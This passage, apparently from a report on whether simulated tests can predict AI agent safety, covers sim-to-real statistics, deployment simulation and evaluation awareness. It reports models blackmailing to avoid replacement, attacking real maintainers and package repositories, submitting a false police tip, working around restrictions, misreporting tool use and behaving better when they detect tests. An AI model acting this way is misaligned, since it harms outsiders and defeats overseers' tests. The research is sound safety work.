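The passes in these sessions came from a software version of the home with virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the test doesn't show directly that the profile can correct the simulator. All the sessions took place in one home, and six of the last eight produced the same twelve outcomes, so those eight are far from independent successes. The table of past delays also did better than the profile in seven of those eight sessions, when the testers controlled the daylight with curtains. Zhan and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that a detailed record of particular devices may be the better guide while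 conditions stay the same, and that the more general profile may do better when they change.

Tests in an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials) produced no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled outcome. At both sites, the software reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The office camera couldn't time events to a fraction of a second, and the second home's trials used software only, so neither site shows whether the lights lagged behind. The false clearance risk measured in one home doesn't apply to every home.

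### What no failures in 240 runs can establish

Imagine a tester who has only the simulator's record of no failures in 240 runs. If p is the simulated failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)²⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 0.0124

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below about 1.2%, but this puts no limit on the real rate. In the smart home, real failure rates were 0%, 8.3%, 17.5% and 100%, depending on what the testers checked, even though no simulated run failed.

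The calculation covers only sampling error, which arises because 240 runs are a limited sample of what the simulator could produce. It does not cover model error, the difference between the simulator's failure rate and the real one. More runs reduce only sampling error. With 24,000 clean runs, the limit on the simulated rate would fall to about 0.012%, but the extra runs would not change how often the camera finds the lights on.

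The settled outcome was right in all 240 physical trials. If those trials were independent, they put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the real failure rate for that check, in that home and under those conditions.

A few real trials can also correct the estimate from a large simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method that runs some trials in both simulation and reality, then uses the difference to adjust the simulated average. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 70 times in reality. The corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%, and its uncertainty depends mostly on the 100 pairs. The method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by a modest 20–25%. It can't be used for a task with no real trials.

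### Robot arms

Studies of robot arms usually test whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) introduced SIMPLER, which became the usual point of comparison. They took policies trained on real robots and ran them in simulated copies of the original test scenes. First they adjusted the simulated motors until recorded commands moved the simulated arm along nearly the same path as the real one. Then they put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. They simplified properties that are hard to measure, such as friction and the exact centre of mass.

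Li and colleagues compared simulated and real success for six policies on three groups of tasks, using one type of robot, and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.92. The policies' errors on recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut for comparing policies, had a correlation of only 0.31 with real success. The whole study used about 1,500 trials. One of the six policies came from the very beginning of training, and almost any simulator would rank it below a finished one. Li and colleagues said they didn't aim to replace real tests.

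The SIMPLER paper also introduced the mean maximum rank violation, because swapping two policies matters little if they are about equally good. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator wrongly ranks against it, then averages these differences over all the policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time and the simulator swaps the last two, the result is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. SIMPLER's average was 0.056.

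Newer policies have proved harder to rank. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five of them on nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, and ranked them separately under changes to the image, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The average Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings was 0.40 for SIMPLER, which had no test with changed objects, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. A little extra training of the policies in REALM raised its correlation to 0.875. With only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and change, some of the disagreement must be noise in the real results.

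REALM was also the only one of the three to get the order of difficulty roughly right. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a changed layout. VLA-Arena showed a changed layout as by far the hardest condition, which would have led a developer relying on it to work on the wrong weakness.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also checked SIMPLER, using five policies and 3,876 episodes, and found a Kendall correlation of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator put eight of the ten pairs of policies in the right order.

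Simulators that reconstruct a particular scene can do better. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results for four types of policy on three tasks. In *DREAM* (2026), the reconstruction preserved the comparisons between policies but nearly always underestimated their success by 7 to 14 points, which is better for a safety test than overestimating it.

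Learned world models have produced some of the highest correlations between simulated and real results. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which included more than 1,600 real trials in total, compared eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy on five tasks. The world model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 for eight policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success differed from real success by an average of 2.4 points across 90 matched sessions.

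Other world models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this with two of them, although it ran only five real trials per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes how this can happen when the robot fails to grasp an object but the generated video still shows the task being completed. Its own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator.

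Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked more closely at the failures. They ran the same policies in seven world models and, for most of the study, in conventional simulators that served as the reference. They also ran each policy in the reference twice, to see how much agreement chance variation allows. The table shows correlations across five policies for DW05, the world model that best tracked success rates:

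| | DW05 | Reference simulator, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| How often each policy succeeds | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| At which stage each policy fails | 0.05 | 0.90 |

DW05 gave some indication of which policies were better, but almost none of where the policies went wrong. The reference was itself a simulator, so there would be a further gap between DW05's results and those on real robots.

Averaging probably explains part of the difference from RoboWorld's 0.989. RoboWorld compared each policy's overall score across many scenes, so errors in different scenes could cancel. Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation within each task before averaging. Errors that cancel are tolerable for choosing between policies, but not for predicting whether a robot will fail at a particular task.

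The world models were especially poor at predicting when a small change makes a robot fail. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply from one scene to the other. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A safety tester who used such a model to find the limits of safe operation would often set them too wide.

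### Conversations and coding agents

Chatbots allow a much larger comparison, because companies can examine what a model does after release. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write one instead. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or giving unsafe help with self-harm. The researchers use the share of bad replies as their forecast, then apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model after its release.

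OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations, with personal identifiers removed, from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 between forecast and real rates, and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

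Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. At the real rate, 100,000 simulated replies would have contained about 35 cases, and chance would practically never reduce that to two. Williams and colleagues located the problem by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This kept the people and their questions the same, so any large difference had to come from the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been only about 2.5. They believe the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served real users, and they have since fixed it.

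Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common between releases, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct 7 times. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was correct 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

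Deployment simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases with a large change and 3 of the 9 others. So the method is most useful when a new model behaves differently, and adds noise otherwise.

This is not quite a test of prediction, because Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release but replaced them afterwards with ones from an improved simulation. They made the replacement before looking at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had favoured their own method. The same type of grader also judged the simulated and the real replies. If it misses some kind of lie in both, the two rates can agree perfectly and both be too low.

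Coding agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files, programs and networks. Letting an unreleased model use the real ones would risk the very damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it much more to work with:

- The original run, so that an identical command could get an identical answer, including a temporary network failure.
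- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that didn't need the network and return the true output.
- A database of earlier commands and the responses to them.
- Read-only access to network services.

The test used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff. A separate GPT-5.4 judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, the judge mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Of these resources, the copy of the code probably matters a great deal, because without it the language model has to guess how stored data changes.

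Because a convincing simulation can still be inaccurate, OpenAI also compared rates of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's rates with simulated tools were just about within the error bars of its real rates. This is encouraging, but the test simulated a model on its own past work. The forecasts for its successor, GPT-5.5, did not include a comparison with what GPT-5.5 later did.

### From harmless tasks to dangerous ones

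The argument for applying these results to dangerous tasks is that a smart plug receives the command "off" through the same software whether it feeds a lamp or a space heater. Zhan and colleagues therefore used lights, since nobody can safely rehearse a false clearance with a real burner. Their risk profile also performed fairly well on a route that had not been physically measured.

Robot studies have also reproduced simulated failures in the real world. Li and colleagues noticed in simulation that one policy was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. They wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same weakness. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, generated videos showed a robot touching a person's hand after the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and a robot closing a laptop on a pair of scissors. Both failures recurred when the researchers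 staged the scenes with props, though they note that props aren't fully representative. As with simulated users, confirming these failures doesn't reveal which others the simulator missed.

Sceptics can point out that agreement falls quickly when conditions change. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a false clearance risk holds only for the exact conditions of the test. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated OpenAI's method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were useful for ordinary chat. But six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks hardly occur in such conversations, and the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

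A high correlation can also fail to show that a simulator is reliable in dangerous settings. *RoboWorld* turned photographs of ordinary scenes into disaster sites, operating rooms and an underwater station, and tested the eight policies there. The results correlated at 0.970 with the policies' scores on the original leaderboard, which come from ordinary surroundings. *RoboWorld* takes the correlation as a sign that the method could support safety tests in such places, but a simulator that changed only the scenery and ignored how working under water differs would also agree with that leaderboard almost perfectly.

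Even agreement with a test designed for serious dangers can be ambiguous. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in WildChat conversations. The ranking nearly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour (Spearman correlation 0.973). A model's everyday conduct may indicate how it will behave when more is at stake, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings too. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

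Simulations can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and we can learn little about it from good forecasts of common lies.

How far agreement carries over from a harmless task to a dangerous one therefore depends on which parts the two tasks share. If an agent's task is to switch off a heater before everyone leaves the house, trials with a lamp on the same plug can show how long the plug takes to cut the power and whether the software reports the cutoff correctly, but not whether a curtain touching the heater has already caught fire.

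## Whether an agent behaves normally when it can tell it is being tested

An AI agent can sometimes work out that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would in real use. A smart plug cuts the power at the same speed in a test as in a home, and a simulated storm, though it can be inaccurate in many ways, doesn't take a different path because it is simulated. The best argument for trusting agent testbeds was that they use the real agent, but a real agent also draws conclusions about whether its surroundings are real.

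### A steering wheel that never turns

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. In these tests, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The engine, fuel and exhaust are real, so the physics is right, but nobody steers. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel and other signs, such as speed and air pressure, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

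Volkswagen designed its software to behave differently during emissions tests. An AI agent may behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because it has learned to adapt to context and its training data probably includes descriptions of AI tests. Small unrealistic details could reveal that it is in a simulation. A kitchen simulator could model the contact between a door and a cat accurately but show ten past ten on the clock in every scene. An emulated bank could keep accurate accounts but give every customer an email address at example.com. Engineers who compared the simulators with real doors or real accounts would find nothing wrong, because these details don't affect the forces or the balances.

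Agents can learn a lot from such details. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Weak clues also add up, and longer tasks give an agent more of them. Suppose that each detail an agent sees is 10% more likely in a simulation than in reality. One such detail barely changes the odds that the agent is in a simulation, but a hundred independent ones multiply them by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. An agent that initially thought one task in 1,000 was simulated would then put the odds at about 14 to 1 in favour of a simulation.

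An agent's ability to tell that it is being tested is a new difficulty for Winsberg's view. Artificial viscosity earned its good record in simulations of gases, which can't detect a test and change their behaviour. Jakobi's method of randomly varying the arbitrary features doesn't solve the problem, because a kitchen with randomly chosen colours may look even less like somebody's home, making the test easier to detect.

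### Two suspicions with opposite effects

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. An agent with simulation awareness thinks that the systems or people around it aren't real. It may then do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. An agent with evaluation awareness, as the paper uses the term, realises that somebody is testing its conduct. It may then behave better than usual, so an unsafe agent can pass the test.

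An agent can suspect that its environment is simulated without suspecting what is being tested. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may correctly assume that its target is simulated but not realise that the testers are also checking which other targets it attacks.

A little arithmetic shows how much evaluation awareness could hide. Let w be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test. The rate of harm that testers observe is then

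observed rate = w × (rate when aware) + (1 − w) × (rate when unaware)

If an agent causes harm in 1% of test runs, but recognises 90% of the runs as tests and never causes harm in those, then it causes harm in 10% of the runs it does not recognise, ten times the rate the testers observed overall. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on how often it causes harm when it does not think it is being tested.

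An agent can behave very differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a model that has already decided against blackmail may be more likely to say that the scenario looks like a test.

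### Measuring what a model has noticed

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a group of people scored 0.92. But a model that recognizes a test when asked may not have noticed it during the task.

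Researchers can instead read the reasoning a model writes while it works. In Anthropic's automated audits in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of transcripts. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In tests that cast models as coding assistants in an AI lab, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked.

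Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's results from three test scenarios, about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because it didn't trust them to represent the model's real behaviour in such extreme situations. According to the system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the test in many runs where it didn't say so.

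In the third method, researchers record the network's internal activity on examples of tests and of real use, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Jord Nguyen and colleagues did this successfully with Llama 3.3 in 2025. A probe can detect awareness that is never stated in the model's output, but it may also be responding to something trivial, such as the layout of test questions.

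A related experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional notes about the kinds of data a program uses) to its code only when it thought it was being evaluated. When they altered its internal activity to suppress the signs of evaluation awareness, the model went back to writing code as it did in normal use, even though the cues that it was being tested were still there. It is less clear how well this works in a model that nobody has trained to behave differently in tests, because its developers don't know in advance how it normally behaves.

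### What greater realism has achieved

The easiest step is to tell the model that everything is real, as Chang and colleagues did in their kitchen scenes. Replaying real conversations avoids many of the cues that it is a test, at least until the agent needs to use a tool. For coding agents, OpenAI's simulated tools were realistic enough to fool another model.

AISI's results suggest that such efforts work on some models and not on others. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a language model wrote every reply from the supposed internet. In one, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of a simulated GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that it had to be real. Most of the eight models said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. GPT-6 Astra was the exception, saying in 89% of its runs that its tool results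 were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others.

A simulation that was realistic enough for one generation of models may therefore not be realistic enough for the next. The track record of a simulation technique can become outdated in this way, unlike that of artificial viscosity.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's exercises grew out of an accident in July 2026, when the institute was testing how well models could break into a simulated network to retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. One of the models, Mythos 5, had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It submitted the code, made several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to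 accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. Mythos 5 called the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, a "persona". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

One explanation was that Mythos 5 had made a mistake about what was real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 explicit or implicit statements that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. For each version, they let the model continue with simulated tools and separately asked it about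 the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to a prohibition than to facts that should have been enough to stop it. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would hurt real people, while Opus 5.5 never attacked.

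Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although the model came out in June 2026. It occasionally argued that independent sources agreed too well. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this motivated reasoning, which probably helped the model justify finishing the task.

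This also affects how to interpret measurements of awareness, because a model that writes that its surroundings are simulated may have noticed real signs of a simulation or may be making an excuse. OpenAI saw such remarks in 0.76% of its internal use of a model on real work.

The replay's obvious weakness is that it was itself a simulation. Mythos 5 read that the maintainer was real before attacking, but the maintainer was simulated, and the model might have suspected this without writing it down. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the model would knowingly attack a real person, but it shows that correcting the model's stated belief isn't enough to stop it. The original incident shows that the behaviour also occurs outside simulations. All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, where the model's job is to attack something.

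The 100 new exercises tested whether other models would do the same:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Said that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

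The later Claude models failed less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, and named it as a purpose of the exercise in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which would normally put its failure rate below about 1%, but that limit applies only to situations it is equally likely to recognise as tests. AISI gives a similar warning about its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research.

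The zero for GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence because, when that model didn't attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task. It might attack more often where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% might overstate how often it would attack real systems, because the model usually said that nothing it did was reaching the real internet, though its actions still broke the rules of the exercise.

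Comparing these results with Anthropic's own tests suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% or less. The two tests counted different actions, but someone who saw only Anthropic's results would have a very different impression of these models from someone who saw only AISI's. In Anthropic's test, the two newer models did harm only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

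### Real systems in a supposedly simulated test

Making tests look real may lead agents to mistake real systems for tests. Anthropic's September report covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

The models differed in what they took to be real. Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to the main public Python package repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model tested whether its connection was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

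Anthropic first explained the incidents as operational failures in which the models believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models said they believed. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. In reruns, the original line of attack stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

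The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, seem to have a different cause. Claude models ran commands on servers with a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and found minimal real-world impact. According to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of them to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model can do this even when it knows that the site it is using is real.

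In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive but didn't rule out forms. The false tip doesn't show whether Haiku thought the site was simulated, because nothing in the task depended on that and the gap in the instructions is enough to explain the tip.

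A model may harm real systems in a test because it misjudges what is real or what it is allowed to do, or because it keeps going regardless. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The network itself has to block internet access, because telling the model in the prompt that there is no internet doesn't isolate it. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic has turned off live access in all its internal evaluations for now. Isolation also needs checking, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited various faults in its sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system.

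Isolating a testbed from the internet makes it easier for the agent to tell that it is being tested. The testbed has to imitate GitHub, email and everything else the agent might use, and any of these imitations could reveal the test. Developers can copy real pages in advance, but the agent may request one that nobody copied. If a failure could hurt someone, testers still have to put isolation first and accept weaker evidence about how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

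### Raising an agent in a closed world

*LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell, proposes keeping agents isolated while letting them behave naturally, by raising them from scratch in a simulated world, or simbox, that contains no information about ours. The world could resemble a detailed video game with pre-industrial technology. Its inhabitants would never have heard of computers, so they would have little reason to suspect that they were running on one. Developers would watch whether agents of a given design came to care about each other, improve the design and start again. Once a design reliably produced kind agents, developers would train it on the real world.

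Defenders of this approach can point out that the simulation doesn't need to be very accurate. An agent that has known only the simulation won't notice that a simulated kitchen looks wrong, because it doesn't know what real kitchens look like. It is also easier to isolate, because it knows of nothing outside the simulation that it could try to reach.

The drawback is that the test covers a design rather than the agent developers will use. That agent will be trained on the real world and will have learned different things. Symons and Alvarado's objection applies here, since a trustworthy method can still produce a faulty product. Today's leading agents don't fit the proposal at all, because they learn about computers, simulations and AI testing from human writing before anyone tests them.

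Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among those who argue that a sufficiently capable system could tell a test from real deployment. If an agent becomes a better physicist than the people who built its simulated world, it may run an experiment whose correct outcome they couldn't compute, or notice that distant objects gain detail only when someone approaches. An agent with harmful aims could then behave well until it was out of the simulation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky add that developers have to run all their tests before an AI can overpower them, but what matters is how it behaves once it can. No simulation can remove that difference, because an AI inside one doesn't yet have real power over anyone.

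One reply is to keep the simulated agents at or below human level, so that they are less likely to find the simulation's flaws. This leaves open whether a more capable agent of the same design would behave the same way. Another reply draws on an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2014, that an AI unable to rule out being in a simulation might behave well even in reality, in case its creators are watching. This works only if doubt about reality makes the AI more careful, but in the 2026 incidents Mythos 5 treated the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead.

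The evidence from current models doesn't settle the dispute. GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks about fabricated tools support Soares, but the research model that mistook the real internet for a copy shows that a capable system can still badly misjudge whether its environment is real. Neither model was trained in a closed world. A fair test of Cannell's proposal would need a generally capable agent trained without human writing, which nobody has built.

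## What can stand in for a trial that nobody can run

Nobody has built Cannell's closed world, and people who have to decide whether an agent is safe can't wait for it. Other fields have also faced trials that were too dangerous to run. Doctors couldn't test an insulin-dosing program by trying it first on a diabetic child, and airlines can't run tests by flying full planes at each other. People in these fields, and in automated driving and nuclear weapons, used simulations and whatever other evidence they could get.

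### Insulin: 300 virtual patients

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that decides the dose. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood glucose so far that she loses consciousness or dies, so developers used to test these programs on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports that three months later the FDA allowed a human trial of a dosing program that had been tested only in simulation.

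The simulator has 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of values for a model with 26 free parameters, such as how strongly insulin slows the liver's production of glucose. Developers can run tests on these patients that would be too dangerous to run on real ones. In one run, a faulty pump emptied its 300-unit insulin reservoir at top speed. In 37.5 minutes, the glucose of a patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 to 70 milligrams per decilitre, the usual threshold for low glucose.

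Kovatchev and colleagues checked some parts of the simulator against real data. Simulated sensor errors closely matched those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. The virtual patients also reproduced glucose curves from children with diabetes and from adults whose glucose doctors had deliberately made mildly low. But Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, still considered the simulator unvalidated against clinical trial data when that project began.

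The developers of the UVA/PADOVA simulator knew that several submodels were inaccurate. The parameters came from 204 people without diabetes, because nobody had equally detailed measurements from diabetics. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014) that the developers changed some of the averages to represent diabetics but assumed that diabetics differ from each other as much as people without diabetes do. They also left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so a virtual patient reacted identically to the same meal at breakfast and dinner. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the simulator also leaves out exercise, which can lower glucose.

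The most dangerous inaccuracy came to light in human trials, when patients had low glucose much more often than the virtual ones. The developers revised the simulator in 2013. Visentin then compared both versions with 24 adults who had each eaten dinner and breakfast during two hospital stays, which gave 96 glucose curves:

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
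| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Share of time with high glucose | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |

The 2008 version missed about half of the low-glucose episodes, the kind of error that causes false clearances, even though Visentin favoured the simulator by matching each real curve with the best-fitting of 100 virtual adults. The test therefore shows that the 2013 version usually contains a suitable virtual patient, but not that its 100 adults together have low glucose as often as real people do. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and breakfast curves of the same person.

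The 2013 version includes glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but this correction was itself partly false. Glucagon release almost certainly depends on insulin levels inside the pancreas. These are very hard to model, so the developers used the insulin level in the blood, which Dalla Man and colleagues call the best they could do.

The simulator's faults did limited harm because the FDA had accepted it only in place of animal trials. Kovatchev and colleagues describe simulation as a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. In the trial that supplied Visentin's 24 patients, staff drew blood every half hour after meals, and every 15 minutes if low glucose seemed imminent. Larger trials followed, and Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the Virginia research, went on sale in the United States after a six-month trial with 168 people.

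Other users have sometimes treated the FDA's decision as broader than it was. Kovatchev and colleagues warned that it was premature to speak of FDA approval, and Dalla Man and colleagues point out that the FDA accepted both versions only for scenarios with a single meal. Yet *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* calls the simulator FDA-approved and highly reliable. The paper tests its controller, which was built partly with deep reinforcement learning, on 20 virtual patients from Simglucose, an open-source program that follows the 2008 version. By 2014, 32 academic groups had used the original simulator and 63 publications had reported results from it, but such wide use doesn't establish that its results were right.

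### Aircraft: the pilot who always obeys

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, tells the pilot to climb or descend. The United States required it after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Real collisions are now far too rare to show whether a new version works. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), passenger and cargo jets have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year. To show with 95% confidence that a new system keeps collisions below that rate, airlines would have to fly with it for about 26 years without a collision.

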